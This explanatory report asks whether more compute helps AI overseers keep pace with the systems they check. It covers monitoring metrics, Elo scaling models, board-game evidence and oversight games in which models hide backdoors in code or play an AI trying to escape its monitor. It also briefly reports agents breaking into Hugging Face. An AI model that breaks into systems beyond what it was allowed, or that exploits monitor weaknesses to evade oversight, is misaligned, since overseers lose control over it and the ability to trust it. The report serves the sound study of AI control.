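# Whether growing compute strengthens AI overseers as much as the systems they oversee

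## What AI oversight is and how computing power enters it

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do, so that people can find faults in time to correct them. A fault may be an ordinary bug, a broken rule or deliberate sabotage. People used to do most of this checking, but developers now give a growing share of it to other AI systems. For example, one model writes software and a second model checks it for defects. Both models run on the same kinds of chips, and both tend to improve when their developer can devote more computing power (compute) to them.

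Suppose a developer has ten times the compute it had when it built its last flagship model. It trains a new flagship that is better at programming and planning, and probably also at producing flawed work that looks sound. It also uses the extra compute to improve the models that check the flagship. Whether the new flagship is better watched than the old one depends on how much the flagship and the models checking it each gain from the extra compute, and on what "better watched" means.

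### The two sides and the compute they use

An *overseer* is an AI system, alone or with people, that checks what another AI system does. For example, a model that reads every code change before it enters a company's software is an overseer. That model and the engineer who reviews what it flags are also an overseer when taken together. The *overseen system* is the AI system being checked, in this case the coding model that wrote the changes. It is usually more capable than the overseer.

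If a developer uses a second copy of its best model to check the first, both may have the same blind spots, and if the model tends to sabotage its developer's work, the copy may too. A cautious developer therefore wants a *trusted model*, one that it is confident will not work against it, often because the model is older or weaker. For example, last year's flagship, after twelve months of heavy use without serious trouble, might be trusted to check this year's.

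Overseers do two different jobs, monitoring and auditing. A *monitor* reads a system's actions or reasoning as it works and flags faults. For example, a monitor might score every command that a coding agent issues and hold the suspicious ones for a person to review. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) An *audit* is an investigation of the model itself for hidden faults. A team might spend the week before a release checking whether a new model gives worse advice to some users than to others, and AI systems can do much of that work.

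Compute comes in two forms. *Training compute* is the computation used to make a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. *Inference compute* is the computation used each time a model runs, and it grows with how long the model reasons. A monitor that works through a page of reasoning before it scores a command uses far more inference compute than one that produces a score immediately. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), larger training runs continue to improve models, and developers have also made large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science by letting models use more compute on intermediate steps before they answer.

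The distinction matters for oversight because a developer can increase an overseer's inference compute immediately, using a model it already trusts. More training compute means a new model, and the developer then has to establish that it can trust that one too.

### Why developers turned to AI overseers

The most obvious reason is the volume of agent work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the people's working time. If those researchers did nothing but watch agents, they would have about two and a half hours for each eight-hour day of agent work. The load is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling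 roughly every month.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen a similar change. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real productivity gain. That warning is fair, but reviewers still have to read the code whether or not it is useful. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

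*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of supervising a system when thorough evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training example. The owner of an office-cleaning robot, for example, could judge its work well after a few hours of inspection, but training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) used the same term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, with methods that keep working past human level.

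Compute affects these two problems differently. The robot's owner can tell whether an office is clean and lacks only the time to check. An inexpensive AI inspector with roughly her standards would solve most of her problem, and more compute would let her run more inspectors. The supervisor Bowman and colleagues describe could inspect the work all week and still not know whether it was right, and a thousand more inspectors of the same ability might not know either.

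### Faults caught and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well a monitor does its job. *Recall* is the share of faults it catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean work it flags by mistake. If an agent makes 10,000 code changes in a week and 100 of them contain a fault, a monitor that flags 80 of the faulty changes has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 clean changes, its false-positive rate is 2%.

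Fewer than three in ten of the 278 alarms the engineer receives are real, even though the monitor's performance looks respectable. Faults are rare, so even a small error rate on clean work produces many false alarms. The developer can make the monitor more sensitive, but this raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless. Comparing two monitors' recall therefore means little unless they have the same false-positive rate. More compute has improved a monitor if the monitor catches more faults for the same number of false alarms.

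Recall is also hard to measure, because someone has to know about the faults that the monitor missed. In ordinary use nobody does, so researchers plant faults themselves or use questions whose answers they already know. Bowman and colleagues describe a more general design called sandwiching, based on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge only at the end how well the non-experts did. The non-experts stand in for the overseers of future systems, who will not have experts to check their results.

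The design works only while someone is better at the task than the model. As systems surpass the best experts, answer keys and accurate estimates of recall become harder to get.

### How fast compute is growing

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The estimate's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, so it could take about 15 to 20 months.

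If a trusted model came out 17 months before the flagship it checks, and both used the amount of training compute the trend predicts for their release dates, the trusted model had roughly a tenth of the flagship's training compute.

Developers' total spending on compute is rising steeply too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a budget grows tenfold in about two years, and the compute it buys grows faster if chips get cheaper. The same page estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold. The amount of agent work that needs monitoring can therefore grow faster than the supply of compute, although the same hardware can also run monitors.

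Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense and that frontier systems will reach that limit around 2027. Growth could then slow, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### Absolute, relative and sufficient strength

People who ask whether oversight is improving often confuse three questions. The first is about *absolute* strength, or whether today's overseer does better than yesterday's on the same work. The second is about *relative* strength, or whether today's overseer does as well against today's systems as yesterday's overseer did against yesterday's systems. The third is about *sufficient* strength, or whether the overseer is good enough given the harm a missed fault would cause.

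A developer can determine whether a new monitor is better than the old one in absolute terms by running both on a fixed set of faulty code changes, at the same false-positive rate, and comparing their recall. If recall rises from 80% to 92%, that is a real improvement, but it was measured on faults that an older model made.

To answer the relative question, the developer has to test the new monitor on the new flagship's faults, which may be subtler. Its recall on those faults could be 92%, 80% or 70%, and the old test can't show which. The answer depends on the *capability gap*, the difference in general ability between the overseen system and the overseer. More compute can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which of the two gets it and how well it is used. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help make AI safer, but concedes that nobody can assume progress on safety will keep pace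 and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Sufficiency brings in quantities that have nothing to do with the monitor. If a system does *N* tasks, a share *f* of them contain a fault, and the monitor has recall *r*, then the number of faults that get through is

missed faults = *N* × *f* × (1 − *r*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how far the relative and the sufficient can come apart.

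| Case | Tasks per week | Share with a fault | Recall | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old flagship, old monitor | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| New flagship, recall holds | 100,000 | 1% | 80% | 200 |
| New flagship, recall rises | 100,000 | 1% | 98% | 20 |
| New flagship, recall falls but faults are rarer | 100,000 | 0.1% | 70% | 30 |

When recall holds at 80%, the monitor has kept up in relative terms, but ten times as many faults get through because there is ten times as much work. To keep the number of missed faults at 20, the monitor would need 98% recall. In the last row, the monitor has fallen behind the system it checks, yet it misses only 30 faults because the new flagship makes fewer of them. A developer relying on this would want to be sure that faults really were rarer, because an overseer that misses more of them also produces records in which they look rarer.

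Whether oversight is sufficient also depends on how severe the missed faults are. One missed act of sabotage in the code that trains the next model could be a disaster, unlike twenty missed bugs in a website's layout. No formula sets how many faults of each kind a developer should accept, so sufficiency depends partly on a judgement about the stakes, which a single event can change. After the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI had evidently concluded that its safeguards were not enough, however much its monitors had improved over the preceding year.

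### Five routes from compute to the overseer

Extra compute does nothing for oversight until it reaches an overseer, and it can do so by several routes.

Computing power affects oversight most directly through cost. Every check uses inference compute, so a developer with a larger budget or lower compute prices can check more of an AI system's work, or check it with a better model. How much this helps depends on how fast the amount of work is growing.

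More training compute makes a model more skilled, so a monitor built on a stronger model should understand more of what it reads and recognise more kinds of fault. But the system it oversees gains skill from the same sort of training. Of the ways compute can strengthen oversight, this is the one where the monitor's strength relative to the system is most in doubt.

A developer can also use more computing power on each check, by letting an existing monitor reason for longer or examine the same work several times. This makes the model no more or less trustworthy, but it helps only with faults the model could find by thinking harder.

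An overseer's access to evidence is separate from its ability to think about that evidence. Overseers can use compute to keep fuller records of what an agent did, or to rerun its code and check the reported result. But compute can't help an overseer find something that left no trace in the material it was given. Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess under the rug. An inspector who has only a photograph of the floor will miss the mess, however long they study the photograph.

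The last route is research, where AI systems can help people design better monitors, run experiments on them and investigate models for hidden faults. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The same system can equally be used to make the next flagship model more capable. How much this route helps oversight therefore depends on how the developer divides compute between safety and capabilities research, and on which kind of research AI speeds up more.

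## When equal growth in compute keeps the gap constant, and when it does not

A simple model can show how an overseer's relative strength changes when both sides get more compute. It needs one rule that converts a difference in skill into a chance of success, and another that converts compute into skill.

### From a difference in skill to a success rate

The first rule comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied it to oversight by treating each attempt to get past an overseer as a game. They gave every model two *Elo ratings*, one for overseeing and one for defeating oversight, because a model may be better at one than at the other. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the overseen system's,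 then

success = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The result is the *oversight success rate*, the share of cases in which the overseer succeeds, for instance by catching a fault. Equal ratings give 50%. If the overseen system is 200 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^0.5, or about 3.16, so the overseer succeeds in 1/(1 + 3.16) of cases, or 24%. If it is 400 points ahead, the overseer succeeds in one case in eleven, or 9%. The 10 and the 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess.

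The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. If the overseer and the system it oversees each gain a thousand points, the overseer still catches 24% of faults, even though both are much stronger.

### From compute to skill

For the second rule, assume that each rating rises by a fixed number of points whenever compute grows tenfold. That number is the *oversight slope*. Call it *g* for the overseer and *h* for the overseen system. If both sides' compute grows by the same factor *k*, the overseer gains *g* × log10(*k*) points and the overseen system gains *h* × log10(*k*), so

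change in the gap = (*h* − *g*) × log10(*k*).

If the slopes are equal, the gap stays the same however large *k* is; otherwise it moves steadily in favour of the side with the steeper slope. The illustrative figures below are for a starting gap of 200 points and a hundredfold increase in both sides' compute.

| Slopes | Gap after 100-fold growth | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 24% |
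| Overseen system's is 50 points per tenfold higher | 300 | 15% |
| Overseer's is 50 points per tenfold higher | 100 | 36% |

After another hundredfold increase in compute, the 15% falls to 9% and the 36% rises to 50%. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate each hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. A small difference in slope would therefore be hard to notice from one model to the next but would matter a great deal over a decade.

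The assumption that skill rises with the logarithm of compute seems reasonable for general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, finds that the estimated capabilities of language models grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This does not establish whether skill at overseeing grows the same way.

### Fixed share, fixed lag and frozen overseer

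So far both sides' compute has grown at the same rate, but that depends on how the developer supplies its overseer with compute. To compare the options, assume that both slopes are 200 points per tenfold increase in compute and that the task favours neither side. The gap then depends only on the ratio of the overseen system's compute to the overseer's.

One policy is to give the overseer a fixed share of the flagship's training compute. With a tenth, the overseer stays 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time, however fast compute grows. Doubling its share to a fifth would raise the rate to 31%. The developer has to increase the overseer's budget as fast as the flagship's, which may be expensive.

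A developer can also use its flagship model from some months earlier as the overseer, which it may do anyway if it wants a trusted model. The gap then equals the frontier's gain during the lag. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month lag means a 2.2-fold difference in compute, or 70 points, and the overseer succeeds about 40% of the time. If compute grows 25-fold a year, the same lag means a fivefold difference, or 140 points, and the success rate is about 31%. To get back to 40%, the developer would have to cut the lag to three months, which would halve the time it has to find out whether it can trust the model.

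A fixed lag therefore keeps the gap constant only while growth is steady. The gap widens if growth accelerates and narrows if it slows. Growth in AI hardware has been uneven, with Epoch AI finding that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. People often state differences between models as lags too. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The difference in skill that lag represents depends on how fast the best models are improving.

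The last policy is to freeze the overseer, perhaps because the developer has examined it thoroughly and doesn't want to repeat the work. The overseer starts level with the flagship at the time and falls another 200 points behind with every tenfold increase in the flagship's compute.

| Policy | Success if compute grows 5x a year | Success if compute grows 25x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of one tenth | 24% | 24% |
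| Six-month lag | 40% | 31% |
| Frozen overseer, after one year | 31% | 17% |
| Frozen overseer, after two years | 17% | 4% |

At the slower growth rate, the frozen overseer looks better than the fixed share for about the first year because it starts level with the system it oversees. A developer that judged the policies on early results could pick the one that gets worse over time.

Better algorithms change these figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If compute itself also grows fivefold, a developer's effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year, and the success rate with a six-month lag would be 30% rather than 40%. An overseer with a fixed share of compute keeps up only if new algorithms help small models as much as large ones. They may not, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic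 Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured algorithmic progress depends strongly on the scale at which a model is trained. If a year's new algorithms multiplied the flagship's effective compute by six but its smaller overseer's by only four, the gap would widen by 35 points a year despite the fixed share.

### An overseer on a fixed budget

A developer might also spend the same amount of money on its overseer every year. The overseer would still improve, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, but more slowly than a flagship model whose budget is growing.

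Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a similar race between two AI developers, one with a constant budget and one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. They measured the difference in loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. In their equations, the difference peaks a little over three years after the two start level. It then shrinks towards zero, because the richer developer's model nears the limit on how well any model can predict text and the other gradually catches up.

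With Elo ratings, by contrast, the same difference in spending would widen the gap by about 110 points every year, without end, if the slope is 200. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) worked out when the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing model closes. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap eventually closes. If it has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A rating that rises with the logarithm of compute grows faster than that, so the gap does not close.

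Their chess example shows how both patterns can hold at once. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion, so the extra strength of a bigger chess engine hardly matters against a fixed opponent, but the bigger engine still beats the smartphone. Similarly, the absolute strength of an overseer on a fixed budget might eventually be close to perfect, so that it catches nearly every fault in a test set from 2026, while its relative strength against the latest flagship falls each year. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to adversarial contests, in which a competitor can win by steering towards situations its opponent doesn't know.

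### The evidence from board games

The cleanest evidence that relative compute can decide who wins comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. The agents' neural networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another in matches of 1,024 games, and set the top of the scale of playing strength using a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes.

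Between random play and perfect play, the best rating an agent could reach rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The slope was the same on every board. Jones sums this up by saying that an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time. (The Elo formula gives 70% for a slope of 500, so two thirds is a round figure.)

A toy model gives a win rate of exactly two thirds for a player with twice its opponent's compute. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. The player with twice the compute draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Jones suggests that each agent might in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but accepts that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

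Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They also showed that a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute implies

success = 1/(1 + (opponent's compute/own compute)^*α*),

where *α* is the slope divided by 400. This is the equal-slopes case again. Total compute has dropped out of the formula, and only the ratio is left. They measured *α* at 0.55 in both games, against about 1.3 for Jones's data, and could not explain the difference, though they suggest that the games or the shapes of the neural networks might account for it.

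*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a longer record to compare the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. Its chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Software changed over those decades, so the correlations are weaker evidence than Jones's controlled experiment, but their slopes are close to those for Connect Four and Pentago.

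| Game | Elo points per tenfold of compute | Success rate with a tenth of the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 5% |
| Go | 246 | 20% |
| Chess | 242 | 20% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | about 220 | 22% |

The slope in the worked examples, 200 points per tenfold increase in compute, is therefore at the low end of what researchers have found in games. With a steeper slope, the same shortage of compute lowers the overseer's success rate more. If oversight resembled Hex, an overseer with a tenth of the flagship's compute would succeed in 5% of cases instead of 24%, and equal growth in compute would keep it at 5%.

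Jones also varied how far the agents searched before each move, which is a form of inference compute. On the 9×9 board, an agent with a tenth of the training compute could match another agent's rating by searching about fifteen times as much. This trade-off held down to a floor at which the agent with more training was hardly searching at all. The result surprised Jones, who had expected inference to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the agent for every position it might meet.

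This is encouraging for a developer with an old trusted model and plenty of spare chips, since a monitor also reviews only one piece of work at a time. But the trade has limits, because each agent's rating levelled off as its search grew, and the overseen system can also be given more time to think.

### Where oversight may depart from the model

Neumann and Gros found that skill rose in a straight line until agents came close to perfect play, then levelled off. Engels and colleagues include this plateau in their model of oversight by using a curve that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, a model can't do the task at all, and above a higher level, extra ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

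Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which side reaches its ceiling first. Suppose the overseer reaches its ceiling when it is 200 points behind. Even if the developer keeps giving it a tenth of the compute, it barely improves, and the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the success rate from 24% to 9%. If the overseen system runs out of better ways to hide faults first, the overseer catches up at the same rate.

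The lower end of the curve matters when the work gets harder. In Hex, the training compute an agent needed to play better than random rose fourfold with each step up in board size. Moving a flagship model from short scripts to whole codebases is loosely like moving it to a bigger board, and its smaller overseer might not yet have enough training compute to do better than chance at judging the work.

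More compute can even make a player worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that agents for Checkers and Oware improved with size up to a point and then declined. At least in Oware, the decline did not come from reaching perfect play, because agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. The larger agents improved at late positions, which came up often but mattered little, at the expense of early positions that mattered more. An overseer trained mostly on common, harmless faults could conceivably go wrong in a similar way.

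Oversight is also asymmetric, because the overseen system produces work and the overseer inspects it. In Hex, by contrast, both players do the same thing, and Jones had every agent play each colour equally often. Fogelson and colleagues similarly point out that attack and defence need not lie on the same scale of performance.

The asymmetry can help the overseer. If a task gave the overseer a built-in advantage of 400 points, an overseer with a tenth of the compute would succeed 76% of the time instead of 24%, and the rate would stay at 76% if both sides' compute grew equally and their slopes were equal. But the slopes need not be equal when the two sides do different jobs. Engels and colleagues measured them with language models and found that the overseer had the steeper slope in some games and the overseen system had it in others.

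A single rating can also hide a weakness. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones points out that they are useless for rock-paper-scissors, where that assumption fails. An overseer might be excellent at finding logical errors but very poor at spotting misleading statistics. Its rating would average the two, and a system that produced mostly misleading statistics would get past it far more often than its rating implies.

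The most serious difficulty is that an average success rate may be the wrong target. If one missed fault can do permanent damage, the relevant measure is the chance of catching every fault. If an overseer has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it has caught them all falls below half after 69 attempts. Engels and colleagues make the same calculation for repeated rounds of oversight in which any failure means permanent loss of control, and express the result as a half-life.

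High success rates also require large Elo leads. An overseer needs a lead of about 800 points to succeed 99% of the time and about 1,200 to succeed 99.9% of the time. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points, gaining the extra 400 requires the overseer's compute to grow a hundredfold relative to the overseen system's. At the slope Jones found in Hex, it requires a little over sixfold relative growth. Equal growth in compute doesn't add to the lead in either case, because the ratio stays the same.

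Repetition can also work in the overseer's favour. Suppose a developer would withdraw a model after catching it in a single act of sabotage. A monitor with only a 24% chance of catching each attempt would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. How useful the monitor is then depends on how much damage the system could do before the first catch, and on whether its attempts are independent. If the monitor misses the first attempt because of a blind spot, it may miss the other nine for the same reason.

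## Measured results from games between overseers and stronger models

Engels and colleagues measured separately how fast overseeing and defeating oversight improve by having language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. Board games can't separate the two rates because both players do the same job. In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the overseen system. Even so, they estimated that an overseer facing a much more capable system would succeed only about 10% of the time in two games, 13.5% in another, and 52% in a game where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

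### How the experiment worked

The experiment used 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o. Every model played each role against every other model and against a copy of itself, for up to 196 pairings per game. Engels and colleagues recorded how often the overseer won in each pairing, then fitted Elo ratings to the results, giving each model one rating per role in each game.

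Each model's measure of general ability is its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. Under the Elo formula, that 274-point gap means voters would prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's about 83% of the time.

The oversight slope here is how many rating points a model gains at a game for each extra Arena point, rather than for each tenfold increase in compute. If a model's rating for overseeing rises by 50 when its Arena rating rises by 100, the slope is 0.5. The overseer's slope is *a*, and the overseen system's slope is *b*.

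If extra compute adds the same number of Arena points to a model in either role, the side with the steeper slope still gains when both sides' compute grows equally. The games can show which side has the steeper slope, but not how quickly it gains, because that depends on how many Arena points the compute adds.

Arena ratings measure ability imperfectly because they partly reflect what voters like. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the stray results among the weaker models. Random errors in the ratings would make both slopes look shallower than they are, but the effect should be about proportionally equal because both slopes use the same ratings. The comparison between the slopes is therefore more trustworthy than either slope alone.

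Rating each model separately in each role also helps distinguish its skill from the advantages of the roles it happened to draw. *Game Arena* (2026), which tests language models in competitive games, warns that ordinary ratings suit two equal players and often confuse the two. Ratings by role can predict results well. For *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), researchers had ten models play a three-player version of the party game Mafia and estimated how good each was at deceiving, disclosing evidence and detecting deception. Tested on 140 combinations of models and roles, their predictions had a squared error 77% lower than random predictions. Their approach also separates detection from disclosure, which a single rating for overseeing would combine even though an overseer may be good at weighing evidence and bad at passing it on.

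### Testing the curve on a counting game

The curve that Engels and colleagues use, with its plateau at each end, has a simple formula. If *x* is a model's Arena rating, its rating at the game is

*E*₁ + slope × (*x* − *x*₁), for *x* between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

The rating stays at *E*₁ below *x*₁, and at a higher value, *E*₂, above *x*₂.

Engels and colleagues used a game with a known solution to test whether real models follow such a curve. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying only "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs that played the game against one another.

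The results broadly followed the curve, with ratings flat for the weakest models, rising with general ability, and levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. The strongest programs had higher ratings when they started, because the rules favour the starting player. If an oversight task reached this plateau, the result would depend on which side the rules favoured, and more compute would not help the other side.

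The counting game is a modest test because models can solve it completely, whereas nobody knows of a perfect strategy for hiding a fault in a large codebase, or for finding one. Engels and colleagues therefore used the Akaike information criterion, a statistic that penalises unnecessary complexity, to choose between a curve with plateaus and a straight line for each oversight game.

### The four games

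In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one mafioso. Each night the mafioso secretly eliminates a villager, and each day the players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. The villagers, who are the overseers, win by voting out the mafioso and lose if only one villager is left with it. Models' ratings in both roles rose roughly in a straight line with their Arena ratings, which measure general ability, but the villagers' slope was steeper, so general ability helped models more in detecting deception than in deceiving.

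In Mafia, as in real monitoring, false alarms do harm. A wrong vote removes an innocent villager and brings the mafioso closer to winning, so a villager can't do well simply by suspecting everyone. But Engels and colleagues tested only games with five villagers and one mafioso, and they caution that other arrangements could change the slopes.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, acting as the overseer, reads the arguments and picks one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected flat ratings from an adversarial game, presumably because a debater's extra skill can help the true answer as much as the false one. They found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither judges nor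 debaters improved much with general ability.

The result also depends on both debaters trying to win. If they cooperated to deceive the judge, one debater's extra skill would no longer offset the other's.

Wargames is a simulation of a fictional company that is close to building a very capable AI. One model plays the AI, which tries to escape, and another plays the monitor that tries to stop it. In each of five rounds, both send a list of five actions to a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pairing, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play.

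More capable monitors did better, while the escaping AI's rating was mostly constant. In a summary of the work, Engels and colleagues instead say that it rose slowly and that its fit was less tidy than the monitor's. They changed the rules to try to make the AI's general ability matter more, but this made little difference. One explanation they offer is that all the models used similar strategies.

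The narrator may also have contributed to the flat slope. It had to judge plans that nobody carried out, and it may not have been able to tell an excellent plan from a decent one. It also reused the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate in 12% of the transcripts. The flat slope in this game is therefore weak evidence that stronger systems would be no harder to contain.

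Backdoor Code gave the least favourable slopes for the overseer. In this game, the overseen system has to add a hidden flaw to a program that otherwise works, and the overseer reviews the code. The overseer started with an advantage, and even the strongest systems got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. But the overseen system's slope was steep and the overseer's was nearly flat, so the overseer would eventually lose its advantage if the trend continued.

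The reason for the steep slope matters a great deal. More capable models did not hide their flaws better. They were simply more likely to produce code that worked, and when Engels and colleagues looked only at the working attempts, general ability made no difference to whether the overseer noticed the flaw. The overseen system's chance of winning has two parts:

chance of getting past = chance the code works × chance the overseer misses the flaw in working code.

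Suppose the overseer misses half the flaws in working code. If the chance that the code works rises from 20% to 80%, the overseen system's success rate rises from 10% to 40%, even though the overseer still misses the same share of flaws. The success rate can't exceed 50% unless models also get better at hiding flaws, because the chance that the code works can't exceed 100%. The steep slope may therefore flatten soon, or it could continue if models more capable than those in the experiment learn to hide flaws better.

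Engels and colleagues plot the slopes but don't give their values. The direction of each result is clear, but readers can't determine from the charts how much faster an overseen system could improve before the overseer's success rate began to fall.

### Why success rises with scale but falls with the capability gap

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than the systems they oversaw, so overseers benefit more when both sides improve together. But the same games predict worse oversight when the overseen system moves further ahead of its overseer.

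If the overseer has Arena rating *x* and the overseen system is *D* points ahead of it, the overseer's lead in the game is

lead = *c* + (*a* − *b*) × *x* − *b* × *D*,

where *c* depends on the rules of the game. When both sides gain the same number of Arena points, *x* rises, *D* stays the same, and the overseer's lead grows if *a* is larger than *b*. When only the overseen system improves, *D* rises and the lead shrinks, provided *b* is above zero. A steep overseer's slope is no help here, because the overseer isn't moving along it.

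The table below uses invented slopes of 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the overseen system and assumes the two are evenly matched when both have an Arena rating of 1200.

| Overseer's Arena rating | Overseen system's Arena rating | Capability gap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1400 | 200 | 36% |
| 1400 | 1600 | 200 | 50% |
| 1600 | 1800 | 200 | 64% |
| 1200 | 1600 | 400 | 24% |
| 1200 | 1800 | 600 | 15% |

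If the gap stays at 200 points, the success rate rises from 36% to 64% as both sides improve. If the overseer stays at 1200, the rate falls from 36% to 15%. A developer that freezes its overseer gets this decline even in a game whose slopes favour overseers.

Between these cases, the ratio of the slopes determines how much faster the overseen system can improve without gaining an advantage. Here the ratio is 1 to 0.5, so the system can gain two Arena points for every point the overseer gains. If the overseer rises from 1200 to 1400 while the system rises from 1400 to 1800, the capability gap doubles from 200 to 400 points, but the success rate stays at 36%.

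If the overseen system's slope were exactly zero, as it nearly was in Debate, a larger gap would make no difference to a single check. In Wargames, the effect of the gap depends on whether the escaping AI's rating is really constant or rises slowly, since even a shallow slope makes a difference over several hundred points.

### Checking a much stronger system in stages

A developer may be able to divide a large capability gap between overseer and target into smaller ones. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. For example, a small model might check a medium-sized one, which then checks the developer's flagship.

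Each step is easier than checking the flagship directly, but there are more steps that can go wrong. If any of them fails, the developer can no longer rely on the chain, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the *n* steps:

success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Engels and colleagues divide the capability gap into equal steps and calculate each *p* with the Elo formula. Suppose that both slopes are 1. Let *D* be the capability gap between the first overseer and the target, and let *A* be the lead an overseer would have over a system with the same Arena rating as itself. Every step then has the same chance of success, and

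success = [1/(1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

If a target is 400 Arena points ahead of the first overseer, and its rating for defeating oversight in the game equals the first overseer's rating for overseeing, then with slopes of 1, *A* is also 400. A single check succeeds 50% of the time because the two ratings are equal.

A third model could sit halfway between them, 200 Arena points above the overseer and 200 below the target. It is 200 points worse than the target at defeating oversight, so the first overseer leads it by 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. Once the developer trusts this middle model, it can oversee the target. It is 200 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it leads the target by 200 points and also has a 76% chance of success. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%.

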